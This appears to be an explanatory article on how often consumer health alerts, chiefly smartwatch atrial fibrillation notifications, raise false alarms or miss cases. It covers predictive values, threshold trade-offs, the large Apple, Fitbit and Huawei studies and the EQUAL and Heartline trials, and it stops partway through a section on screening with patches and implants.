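# False alarms and missed warnings in consumer AI health alerts

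## What is a consumer health alert, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A consumer health alert is a warning about a possible illness that software gives to a member of the public without a clinician in between. Examples include a watch notification that the wearer's pulse looks irregular and a chatbot's advice to go to hospital for a headache. An alert system can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert given to someone who does not have the condition. A missed warning occurs when someone who has the condition gets no alert, or gets advice too mild for the case. With a given sensor and algorithm, a maker can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

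### The products

Consumer health alerts come from symptom checkers, chatbots, and sensors that run in the background in watches, fitness bands and rings. Some sensor readings are close to direct measurements, while others are estimates that algorithms produce. In Berg's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*, the internist Aliasgar Chittalia puts heart rate in the first group and stress scores and sleep quality in the second. Some features look for one named disease, such as atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that is often intermittent and unnoticed and raises the risk of stroke. Others only compare today's readings with the wearer's usual ones, so their alerts are vaguer. A raised resting heart rate may mean an infection, but it may also follow a bad night's sleep or a few drinks, as Engadget's *How your smartwatch and AI might detect early signs of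 illness* points out.

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks the user fixed questions, then gives a list of possible causes or a level of urgency, such as self-care, a doctor's appointment or an ambulance. A chatbot has no fixed questions. The user writes in ordinary language, and a language model composes a reply that includes any warning in its text. These products are becoming less distinct. Since July 2026, people in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so a chatbot's answer can now be based partly on readings from a watch.

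Whether the person asked for a health opinion matters as much as the type of product. Someone who opens a symptom checker has a complaint and wants an opinion on it, while someone whose watch buzzes with a warning was thinking about something else and probably feels well. An unsolicited alert is a health warning that software sends to a person who did not ask about the condition at that moment, even if they switched the feature on during set-up months earlier. Chatbots can give unsolicited alerts too. For example, a user might ask for a running plan and mention chest pain in passing, and the chatbot urges them to go to the emergency department.

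Green, Haase and Spalletta (2025), in *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence*, drew on interviews with 43 Danish general practitioners, one of whom called heart notifications from watches "unauthorized screening". The phrase fits because screening means testing people who have no symptoms. A health service normally wants evidence that early detection improves health before it starts a screening programme, but Green and colleagues argue that watches are rolled out first and the evidence comes from their use. Unsolicited alerts should also be treated separately for an arithmetical reason, which is that they go to groups in which few people are ill, so any given alert is less likely to be correct.

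### From a pulse to a message

Most background alerts involve the same stages: a signal, a quality filter, a score, a threshold and a message. The irregular-pulse alert is a convenient example because researchers have described in some detail how it works.

The signal comes from photoplethysmography (PPG), which uses light to measure the pulse. In *Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring*, Charlton, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) explain that a small lamp on the back of the watch shines light into the wrist and a detector beside it records how much comes back. The amount varies with the volume of blood in the arteries, which rises and falls with each heartbeat. Movement, a loose strap and cold skin also affect it.

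The quality filter deals with that interference by removing frequencies too slow or too fast to be a pulse, then rejecting stretches of signal that still look unreliable. *High-Reliability Signal Quality Validation for Biosignals Using Sensor Fusion and Software Indices* describes one common check, which treats a sudden jump in the gap between heartbeats as a sign of motion because these gaps normally change smoothly. This is awkward for detecting AF, which also causes sudden jumps. The filter therefore lets arm movements through as arrhythmia if it is too lax and discards real arrhythmia if it is too strict.

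The algorithm in *Fully Automated Photoplethysmography-Based Wearable Atrial Fibrillation Screening in a Hospital Setting* labels each minute of signal as arrhythmia, normal rhythm or noise. It allows up to 18 seconds of disturbance in a minute that looks normal, but no more than 3 seconds in one that looks like arrhythmia. Requiring a cleaner signal for an alarm than for an all-clear should reduce false alarms, but it must also suppress some true ones.

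The software computes a score from the signal that remains. For AF, the score is usually based on how much the gaps between beats vary. Charlton and colleagues plot each gap against the next one on a graph, where the points cluster in normal rhythm and scatter in AF. A wider scatter gives a higher score. The alert threshold is the score above which the software sends a warning, though a single high score is rarely enough. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Apple Watch algorithm that analyses one minute of pulse every two hours. After an irregular reading, the watch samples every 15 minutes, and it sends the alert once five out of six samples have crossed the irregularity threshold. A continuous episode must therefore last about an hour and a quarter to trigger the alert.

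Missed warnings can arise at any of these stages. The episode may be too short, may fall between two samples, or may happen while the wearer is walking and the filter is discarding all readings. The wearer can't tell any of these cases from good health, because the watch gives no alert whether it has taken many normal readings or hardly any usable ones.

### Alert against illness

Each user of such a product falls into one of four groups, depending on whether they received an alert and whether they have the illness.

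| | Has the condition | Does not have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No alert** | Missed warning (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

Four measures follow from the table. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define them as follows, here in the vocabulary of alerts:

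- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the alert flags: correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + missed warnings).
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the alert leaves alone: correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms).
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerted people who have the condition: correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms).
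- Negative predictive value is the share of people without an alert who do not have the condition: correct silences ÷ (correct silences + missed warnings).

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, among people whose health is already known, and are the measures an engineer wants. The predictive values are calculated along the rows, starting from the alert, which is the only information the watch's owner has.

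Much of the practical difficulty in filling in the table comes from needing a better test to settle who is ill. A condition that comes and goes may be absent on the day of that test, and a correct alert is then recorded as a false alarm. The bottom row, which covers people who received no alert, is even harder to fill in. A company can estimate the positive predictive value fairly cheaply by offering follow-up tests to the few people who received an alert. To estimate the sensitivity, it would have to test a large number of people who received none. Johnson and colleagues found that none of the studies of AF detection with wearables had compared the pulse sensor with continuous monitoring across the full study population.

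Symptom checkers and chatbots give degrees of urgency rather than a yes or no, so their errors need slightly different terms. Researchers test these tools on vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed right answer, and compare the advice with that answer. Advice that is less urgent than the case needs is called under-triage, the equivalent of a missed warning. Advice that is more urgent than needed is called over-triage, the equivalent of a false alarm.

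### The same alert in two groups

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition, and it affects what an alert means more than most people expect. In an invented example, an alert with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is used on 100,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 1 person in 1,000 is ill, compared with 1 in 20 in the second.

| Per 100,000 people | 1 in 1,000 ill | 1 in 20 ill |
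|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 4,500 |
| Missed warnings | 10 | 500 |
| People without the condition | 99,900 | 95,000 |
| False alarms | 999 | 950 |
| Correct silences | 98,901 | 94,050 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 83% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Nothing about the alert has changed between the columns. In the low-prevalence group the 1% error rate applies to 99,900 healthy people and yields 999 false alarms, which swamp the 90 correct ones. In the other group the false alarms are almost as numerous, but there are 4,500 correct alerts to set against them. Monaghan and colleagues give the general formula:

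Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the low-prevalence group this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.08.

An alert with a predictive value of 8% can still be useful. It raises the person's chance of being ill about eightyfold, from 0.1% to 8%, which may well justify a cheap and harmless second test but would hardly justify treatment. The negative predictive value of 99.99% makes the watch seem more informative than it is, because people in that group already had a 99.9% chance of being healthy before using it.

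The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. Monaghan and colleagues treat this as a good working rule but note that features of a study or population can create exceptions. For instance, an alert will catch a larger share of the ill people in a group if their episodes are longer or more severe.

Wearers also tend to be healthier than other people, which lowers prevalence. *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults* analyses a 2024 national survey in which users averaged 44.9 years of age and non-users 51.5, and 12.6% of users rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 20.4% of non-users. A predictive value from a heart clinic is therefore a poor guide to how reliable an alert is for a typical buyer.

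### Moving the threshold

The scores of ill and healthy people overlap. Some healthy people have irregular pulses, and some people with AF have a fairly regular pulse on a given day. Wherever the maker sets the threshold, a few people will be misclassified. Lowering it catches more ill people but also alerts more healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse.

The standard way to show this trade-off is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of ill people who get an alert (vertical axis) against the share of healthy people who get one (horizontal axis). The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody gets an alert, to the top right, where it is so low that everybody does. For a useful score, the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens out. A score no better than a coin toss gives a straight diagonal line, and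 a perfect one would pass through the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves the product along its curve, but reaching a higher curve takes a better sensor, a better algorithm or more data.

As an alert is made more sensitive, each extra case it finds can bring more false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical alert, which has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, could also run at a strict setting, with 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, or at a loose one, with 97% and 95%. Among 100,000 people of whom 100 are ill, the strict setting finds 70 and causes about 100 false alarms. The original setting finds 20 more ill people and adds about 900 false alarms, or 45 for each extra case. The loose setting finds only 7 more than the original and adds about 4,000 false alarms, or about 570 for each extra case.

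Real tests behave the same way. Monaghan and colleagues use data on 2,162 men who had biopsies for suspected prostate cancer. Each man's score was the level of a blood protein divided by the size of his prostate. At a threshold of 0.08, the test caught 98% of the significant cancers, missing 10, but it also flagged 1,400 men who had none. At 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose from 16% to 57%. At those rates, false positives would roughly halve, to about 715, while missed cancers would rise from 10 to about 140.

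Single-figure summaries of accuracy tend to hide this trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In *Beyond accuracy*, Habibzadeh (2026) compares two hypothetical tests in 1,000 people, 200 of them ill. The first has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the second has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both have the same Youden's index, a common summary that adds sensitivity to specificity and subtracts one. But the first test produces 10 missed cases and 160 false alarms, while the second produces 40 of each. Habibzadeh proposes reporting how many people must take a test for one error to occur, along with a measure of which type of error dominates.

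An error count alone would favor a watch that never sends alerts over the hypothetical alert described here. In the low-prevalence group, the hypothetical alert is wrong for about one person in 99. The silent watch would be wrong for only one in 1,000, because it would miss the 100 ill people but raise no false alarms. A sensible choice of threshold therefore has to weigh how much harm each kind of error does.

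### Small rates, many people

In February 2026, 37% of US adults had a smartwatch, according to Pew Research Center's *About 4 in 10 U.S. adults have a smartwatch*. That is roughly 100 million people. The figure comes from the same survey of 5,119 people as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*. In Germany, 34.8% of adults aged 18 to 74 used some kind of wearable in January 2026, according to Hajek and König's *Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use* (2026). If 100 million wearers had the invented alert switched on, and 1 in 1,000 of them were ill, it would send about a million false alarms and miss 10,000 people who were ill.

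Johnson and colleagues make a similar calculation with real notification rates. In two large studies, 0.8% of participants received an irregular-rhythm notification, correct or not, within months. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the estimated 560 million smartwatch users worldwide would receive one. Monitoring each of their hearts for a week would produce 31 million days of recordings. The estimate is rough because the user count comes from a statistics website and not every owner has the feature on, but the workload would be trivial only if the estimate were far too high.

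Repeated readings also increase the chance of an error. A watch that takes a reading every two hours takes 4,380 in a year. If just 1 reading in 10,000 falsely crossed the threshold, and the errors fell at random, about 35% of healthy wearers would have at least one false reading within the year. Requiring several samples to cross the threshold, such as five out of six, helps prevent these errors from triggering alerts. Such rules work less well when the cause of the error persists, as when a wearer with a healthy heart often has extra beats. Because errors accumulate over repeated readings, a specificity figure is hard to interpret unless the maker states whether it applies to a reading, a day or a year of wear.

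Chatbots operate on a comparable scale. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data*. If one in a thousand of them were wrongly reassured, that would be more than 230,000 people a week.

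## When a watch reports an irregular heartbeat, how often is it right?

When researchers monitored wearers' hearts at the same time as the watch, 84% of Apple Watch alerts and 98% of Fitbit alerts coincided with atrial fibrillation (AF). Both figures come from people who had already had one alert, so a typical owner's first alert is probably right less often. In the same Apple study, 34% of people who had received an alert had AF during a week of monitoring that began about two weeks later. Missed warnings are harder to count, but the available studies suggest that the alerts miss about three in ten people who have AF while wearing the device.

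### How a watch infers AF

Atrial fibrillation disturbs the signals that set the heartbeat, so the pulse becomes irregular. Watches check for this while the wearer is still, but manufacturers differ in how often their devices take readings and how many irregular readings trigger an alert.

*Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* (Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) describes a further condition in Apple's rule of five irregular readings out of six. After two regular readings in a row, the watch goes back to its slow schedule of one reading every two to four hours. A half-hour pause in AF can therefore cancel a nearly complete count.

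Fitbit's software works on a more continuous signal. It divides the pulse into five-minute windows, each overlapping the previous one by half (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*). It sends an alert after 11 irregular windows in a row, or 30 unbroken minutes of irregular pulse.

Huawei's devices took a one-minute reading every ten minutes, according to *Mobile photoplethysmographic technology to detect atrial fibrillation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019). After ten readings, the software sent an alert only if all ten looked like atrial fibrillation (AF). With more readings, a smaller share had to look like AF. The team set that share to give the highest sensitivity at which more than 85% of alerts would be right.

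All three rules lower sensitivity somewhat to avoid false alarms. The review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 71% of the Apple Watch's individual irregular readings matched AF on a simultaneous heart recording, compared with 84% of its full alerts, which gives a rough idea of how much its rule helps. As possible causes of the remaining false alarms, Johnson and colleagues mention extra beats and the normal variation of a healthy pulse, either of which could in theory produce enough irregular readings to trigger an alert. The cardiologist Michael Rosenberg, interviewed by Kelley (2026) in *What Your Heart Doctor Wants You to Know About Wearables*, adds movement, sweat and interference.

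### The recording that the wearer takes by hand

Many watches can also take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. This test is separate from the background alert, but the two are easily confused because both can report AF. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) describes the procedure. The wearer touches a second electrode on the watch case with a finger of the other hand and holds still for 30 to 40 seconds. This gives one of the 12 views of the heart that a hospital ECG provides. Software then labels the recording as normal rhythm, AF or inconclusive.

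Reported accuracy depends heavily on how researchers treat inconclusive results. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* summarises a test of the Apple Watch ECG in 734 patients, 21% of whom had AF. Sensitivity was 88% and specificity 98% when researchers excluded recordings the software could not classify, but 69% and 81% when they counted those recordings as errors. The second pair is closer to what a wearer experiences in a single attempt, because an inconclusive recording doesn't give them an answer.

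A wearer can repeat an inconclusive recording, and Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022) allowed up to three attempts in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*. Repetition should help more when the cause is a shaky hand than when it lies in the heart. Stump and colleagues report that people with inconclusive recordings more often have weak electrical signals, extra beats or slow conduction.

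A doctor can usually tell from the recording whether it shows AF. In a comparison of five devices that Stump and colleagues cite, 17% to 26% of recordings were inconclusive, but cardiologists could interpret 95% of those. Stump and colleagues also show a recording that a Samsung watch labelled as AF but a specialist read as a normal rhythm with one extra beat. European and American guidelines accept a single-view ECG as proof of AF once a physician has reviewed it, but treat a pulse alert only as a reason to take an ECG.

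### The three large studies

Most of what researchers know about background alerts comes from studies of Apple, Fitbit and Huawei devices published between 2019 and 2022. Apple sponsored the study of its device, and Fitbit funded the study of its own. The Huawei study lists public funders, although Huawei developed the algorithm.

The Apple Heart Study began in November 2017 and enrolled people who already owned an Apple Watch and had no known AF. The study asked anyone who received an alert to have a video consultation, then mailed them an adhesive ECG patch to wear for up to a week (Stanford Medicine, 2019). Fitbit's study followed nearly the same plan in 2020. In China, doctors gave Huawei users who received alerts an examination, an ordinary ECG or a 24-hour recording.

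| | Apple | Fitbit | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 419,297 | 455,699 | 187,912 |
| Typical age | 41 (mean) | 47 (median) | 35 (mean) |
| People alerted | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) | 424 (0.23%) |
| Alerted people with usable follow-up | 450 | 1,057 | 262 |
| AF found at follow-up | 153 (34%) | 340 (32%) | 227 (87%) |
| People alerted again during an ECG recording who had AF at that time | 72 of 86 (84%) | 221 of 225 (98%) | Not measured |

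The Huawei result looks far better than the other two at follow-up, even though a 24-hour recording is less likely to catch intermittent AF than a week-long patch. This may be because the strict rule picked out people who were in AF much of the time. The 424 alerted users had 265,139 suspected episodes, or more than 600 each on average. Doctors could also use a patient's medical history, and at least 29 of the 227 people with confirmed AF already had a diagnosis.

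The 87% is more useful than the 91.6% predictive value that reviews often quote for Huawei, because the 91.6% counts episodes instead of people. Guo and colleagues divided the 186,956 suspected episodes in patients with confirmed AF by the 203,985 in everyone they followed up, so a person with thousands of episodes counts thousands of times. They also had no simultaneous ECG to check whether each episode was AF.

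All three studies lost many participants after the alert. CMA Joule reports that only 945 of the 2,161 people alerted in the Apple study had the consultation. Of those, 174 already had an AF diagnosis and others were ineligible, which left 658 eligible for a patch. A longer Huawei follow-up covered more than 2.8 million people, according to Fierce Biotech's *ACC*, but Medical Xpress (2022) reports that only 53.3% of those alerted completed a clinical follow-up.

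### Why 34% does not mean that two thirds were false alarms

The patch could only find AF that occurred while the person was wearing it. Suppose every alert is correct and each alerted person has one episode a month, at random. A patch worn later for a week would find AF in only about one person in five. The other four correct alerts would look like false alarms.

The general relation is simple, if one ignores AF that turns up by coincidence:

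Share with AF on the patch = share of alerts that were right × chance that a person with AF has an episode during the patch week

In the Apple study, the patch found AF in 34% of the people who returned one after a first alert. If 84% of those alerts were right, the chance of an episode during the patch week would have to be about 40% for people whose alerts were right. If only half were right, it would have to be 68%. Since that chance cannot exceed 100%, at least about 34% of the first alerts must have been right among people who returned a patch. The true minimum is slightly lower because a patch can also find AF in someone whose alert was wrong. Lubitz and colleagues note that two weeks of patch monitoring finds AF in up to about 5% of adults who have had no alert, and allowing for that rate lowers the minimum to about 30%.

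The Fitbit data give some reason to think the true share is well above the minimum. If the first alerts had mostly come from a lasting but harmless irregularity, such as frequent extra beats, the devices should have kept sending alerts while the patch showed no AF. This happened to only 11 of the 1,057 people who wore a patch. Among the 717 people whose patch showed no AF, the Fitbit almost never sent an alert. Intermittent AF would explain that pattern, but so would a one-off measurement error, and the study can't separate the two.

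### Testing the "four out of five" claim

The physician Chuck Dinerstein is much more pessimistic about the same study. In *Wearables*, he concludes that "four out of five alerts were false alarms" because only about 18% of alerted people received a clinical diagnosis of AF. The 18% seems to come from a survey at the end of the study. MedTech Dive reports that 404 alerted people said in the survey that they had a new AF diagnosis, which is 18.7% of the 2,161 people alerted. But only 929 of them answered the survey. The calculation counts the other 1,232 as healthy, though nobody knows whether they had AF.

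Dinerstein also gives a figure of 16%, from dividing the 153 people with AF on the patch by the 945 who had a consultation. That calculation treats the 174 people who told the study doctor they already had AF as false alarms. Adding them to the confirmed cases raises the share to 35%, even if everyone who failed to return a patch was healthy. The 7% that Dinerstein quotes for Fitbit has the same flaw, since it matches 340 confirmed cases divided by all 4,728 people alerted, most of whom never wore a patch.

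Each of these fractions is arithmetically correct, and each answers a narrower question than the one a worried owner has.

| Apple Heart Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 153 of 2,161 | 7% | Alerted people in whom the study's own patch confirmed AF |
| 404 of 2,161 | 19% | Alerted people known to have reported a new diagnosis |
| 153 of 450 | 34% | Patch wearers who had AF in one later week |
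| 404 of 929 | 43% | Survey respondents with an alert who reported a new diagnosis |
| 72 of 86 | 84% | People alerted again while wearing the patch who had AF at that time |

None of the rows gives the probability that a first alert is right, which is what the owner wants to know. The 84% comes closest because it comes from comparing the watch with an ECG at the same moment, but it is probably too high for a first alert. Everyone in that comparison had already had one alert, so AF was more common among them than among watch owners in general. Lubitz and colleagues make the same point about their 98%, which also leaves out 16 people whose ECG the cardiologists could not interpret. In the full patch reports, 230 of the 241 people with a second Fitbit alert (95%) had AF at some time during the week.

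A range of 30% to 84% seems defensible for the share of first Apple alerts that are right, with the upper half more likely than the lower. Even at the low end, few wearers would get a false alarm. If 84% of the 2,161 alerts were right, about 350 participants had a false alarm, or 1 in 1,200 over roughly four months. If only 30% were right, about 1,500 did, or 1 in 280.

### The newer accuracy studies

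More recent figures are higher and look more precise. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 studies with about 17,000 patients and reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. These figures don't show much about the accuracy of background alerts, because most of the studies tested ECGs that patients took manually, often in hospital. The median age was 66.5, and about 11% of the patients had AF. Some studies excluded poor recordings. Results also varied greatly between studies, and a statistical test suggested that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

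The pooled specificity of 97% is a poor estimate for background alerts. At that specificity, the Apple Heart Study would have produced more than 12,000 false alarms, but the watches alerted only 2,161 people in total. Even if every alert had been wrong, the specificity over the study would have been about 99.5%. Requiring repeated irregular readings evidently makes the background alert much more specific than a single test, but it also likely lowers the sensitivity to well below 95%.

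Reviews from late 2026 still use the old studies. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection*, published in November, begins its table of selected trials with the Apple, Huawei and Fitbit studies. Stump and colleagues, writing in October, take their predictive values for pulse alerts from the Apple and Huawei studies. The products have changed since those studies. The Apple study used watches from 2018 or earlier, and Johnson and colleagues say that Apple has not published details of later versions of its algorithm.

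### The alerts that never come

Wasserlauf and colleagues could count missed warnings because their 30 participants already had implanted heart monitors. All had a history of intermittent AF, which put them outside the group for whom the FDA had cleared the feature. Each wore an Apple Watch for six months, and Apple had no part in the study.

Eleven participants had AF lasting at least an hour while wearing the watch, and eight of them received an alert. With so few people, the true sensitivity could be from about 40% to 95%. The watch caught 21 of the 35 episodes that occurred while it was worn and gave one false alarm. The implants recorded another 35 episodes while the watch was off the wrist, so alerts covered only 30% of all episodes.

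An earlier study by the same group shows that a more sensitive system can also raise more false alarms. It used an Apple Watch with an ECG wristband and an experimental app that took a heart rate reading every five seconds, even when the wearer was moving. The system caught 96% of the episodes lasting an hour or more, but only 40% of its detections were right. The hardware and algorithm both differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the detection threshold, though the result is in the expected direction.

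Fitbit's sensitivity was similar to Apple's. Of the 340 people whose patch recorded AF, 68% also had an alert that week. This comparison included episodes as short as 30 seconds, which are too brief to meet the 30-minute rule. Movement probably caused many of the other misses. Lubitz and colleagues obtained a usable signal for a median of eight hours a day, mainly during sleep, and 76% of the alerts came during sleep. Yet 22% of the people with AF had it only while awake. Someone who charges the device overnight therefore isn't wearing it when it works best.

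A survey in the Apple study fits with other evidence that many cases go unnoticed, but it can't establish the watch's sensitivity. MedTech Dive reports that 404 respondents with an alert said they had received a new AF diagnosis, as did 3,070 of the 293,015 without one. Taken literally, these figures would mean far more missed cases, with the watch alerting only 12% of the people with a new diagnosis. But the 3,070 are just 1% of the respondents without an alert, and nearly all of them could be errors if 1 person in 100 misread the question or misremembered a diagnosis. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people should not use a watch to rule AF out.

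The background alert can also miss rhythm disorders that leave the pulse regular, as atrial flutter, a close relative of AF, often does. A hand-taken ECG is not much help, since Stump and colleagues cite a sensitivity of only 25% for automatic detection of typical flutter. They also describe a patient whose heart beat regularly at 248 beats a minute during a 15-minute attack. That was too fast for a handheld ECG device's software to analyse, but a doctor could read the recording.

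Age affects how often people receive an alert more clearly than it affects whether the alert is right. Among participants aged 65 and over, 3.1% in the Apple study and 3.6% in the Fitbit study had an alert, several times the overall rates. The simultaneous predictive value was slightly lower for this group, at 78% for Apple and 97% for Fitbit, even though AF is more common at that age, which might be expected to make alerts more reliable. The samples are small, and everyone in the comparison had already had an alert, so this is weak evidence on whether age affects reliability. Evidence is scarcest for some of the people at highest risk. Barrera and colleagues found only one study of a watch in people who had had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The watch's sensitivity was 60%, with a margin of error from 15% to 95%.

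Skin tone could matter because darker skin absorbs more of the green light that the sensor uses. According to Wasserlauf and colleagues, Apple's internal tests found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between skin tones, and nearly 5% of the people tested had the darkest type on the standard scale. Independent evidence is lacking. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* criticises the Fitbit study for breaking down its results by age but not by race. In the Fitbit study, 73% of participants were white, as were 27 of the 30 people with implanted monitors, so neither group provides much evidence about how well the alerts work on dark skin.

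## Does finding atrial fibrillation with a watch prevent harm?

Screening older people with a watch finds more atrial fibrillation (AF) than usual care, but it is much less certain that the extra diagnoses prevent strokes. In the Dutch EQUAL trial, doctors diagnosed AF in 9.6% of patients who wore an Apple Watch for six months and in 2.3% of those who had usual care. The trial was far too small to show an effect on strokes. Larger trials with patches, handheld recorders and implants also found more AF, but at best a small health benefit. Treating the brief AF that implants detect prevents some strokes but also causes serious bleeds.

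### From an alert to a prevented stroke

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly, so blood can pool there and clot. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, which slow clotting, cut the risk of stroke by about two thirds in people whose AF was diagnosed in the usual way. A correct alert can prevent a stroke only if the wearer acts on it, an ECG confirms the AF, a doctor prescribes an anticoagulant, and the wearer keeps taking it. The AF must also be dangerous enough for the drug to prevent more harm than it causes through bleeding.

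Watches can miss atrial fibrillation (AF) even in the patients for whom detection matters most. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, discusses a trial of two watches in people who had recently had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The watches could detect AF, but their sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the device.

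Alerts also often go unconfirmed because many people never follow them up, as happened in the Apple Heart Study. Even people with confirmed AF do not always need an anticoagulant to prevent strokes. Doctors estimate stroke risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which adds points for age, female sex and conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure and an earlier stroke. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, doctors typically recommend treatment once the estimated risk reaches 2% a year, which corresponds to a score of 2 in men and 3 in women. A healthy 40-year-old scores 0 or 1, so a correct alert would not normally lead to anticoagulant treatment, though it may still help, for instance by explaining palpitations.

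### The EQUAL trial

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 437 patients aged 65 or over at two Dutch centres. All had stroke-risk scores high enough to justify an anticoagulant if they had atrial fibrillation. Half received an Apple Watch to wear for at least 12 hours a day and recorded a 30-second ECG whenever they had symptoms or the watch reported an irregular pulse.

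After six months, 21 of the 219 patients with a watch had a new AF diagnosis, compared with 5 of the 218 without a watch. That is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened, with a margin of error from about one in 9 to one in 34.

Most of the additional AF cases found in the watch group caused no symptoms. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) reports in *EQUAL* that 12 of the 21 patients with AF in the watch group (57%) had no symptoms, leaving nine who did, while all five in the control group had symptoms. The value of the watch in this trial therefore depends mainly on whether silent AF is worth finding.

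False alarms were nearly as common as correct ones. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 37 patients had at least one watch ECG initially labelled as AF, and 17 of them did not have AF. Patients took these ECGs by hand, so the figures don't show how many background pulse alerts were wrong.

In the trial, two trained cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed any suspected arrhythmia with a cardiologist, which limited the harm a wrong label could cause. An ordinary buyer can get the same label when clinics are closed and has to find a doctor to read the recording. The senior investigator, Michiel Winter, told TCTMD that the trial had shown the feasibility of "population-based screening" in high-risk people. That claim seems too strong, because the patients came from cardiology clinics and the result reflects the combined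 effect of the watch and the review service.

All the patients with diagnosed AF started an anticoagulant. One patient in the watch group had a stroke and another died of cardiovascular disease, while two in the control group had heart attacks. Emergency department visits were slightly less common in the watch group (5.9% versus 8.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 16 extra patients were too few for treatment to have a visible effect on strokes in six months. Even if it lowered each patient's yearly stroke risk by a generous two percentage points, it would have prevented about a sixth of one stroke in that time.

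### What Heartline can and cannot settle

Heartline is a much larger American trial with conditions closer to ordinary use. It enrolled 34,244 people aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them, in a 3:1 ratio, to use a heart-health app with or without an Apple Watch. If the watch reported an irregular rhythm, the app told the wearer to seek medical care, so the diagnosis depended on the wearer's own doctor instead of a dedicated team.

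The trial's main outcome is the time until a doctor diagnoses AF, and the researchers check the diagnoses against insurance claims. Strokes, other cardiovascular events, deaths and anticoagulant use are secondary outcomes. BiotechHunter's *A Study to Investigate if Early Atrial Fibrillation (AF) Diagnosis Reduces Risk*, a copy of the registry entry, gives January 2025 as the completion date, and TCTMD expected the results at the ACC meeting in late March 2026. Two papers from the trial, published in September 2025 and April 2026, cover engagement and recruitment, not diagnoses, strokes or bleeds.

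Those papers do help show how far the eventual results will apply to other people. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that 93% of participants were still using the app at least weekly after one year, and 86% after two. The researchers designed the app to keep people involved, with health lessons and reward points. A watch bought in a shop comes with no such programme, so its owner may be less likely to see a doctor after an alert.

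Participants were also a selected group. *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people installed the study app 321,272 times, but the number who completed enrolment was only 11% of that figure. Of those who gave their racial background, 93% were White and 2.7% were Black.

Even a trial of this size may not settle whether the watch prevents strokes. The watch group had about 25,000 participants; the other figures here are invented but plausible. If the watch led to an extra AF diagnosis in 2% of the group, or 500 people, and treatment lowered each of those people's stroke risk by one percentage point a year, it would prevent five strokes a year. If 0.5% of the group would otherwise have a stroke each year, the total would fall from 125 to 120. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small, so a finding of no effect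 on strokes would not show that the watch was useless.

Another Apple Watch trial counts strokes, major bleeds and deaths over two years, according to Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations. In January 2026, the trial's organisers expected to finish that September.

### Screening with patches, recorders and implants

Trials with other devices have followed more people for longer. In LOOP (2021), Svendsen and colleagues gave 1,501 Danes aged 70 to 90 an implanted continuous heart monitor and compared them with 4,503 people who had usual care. In GUARD-AF (2024), Lopes and colleagues tested a 14-day ECG patch in Americans aged 70 or over. *AMALFI* (ACC, 2025) describes a British trial that mailed a similar patch to older patients (average age 78) at moderate to high risk of stroke.

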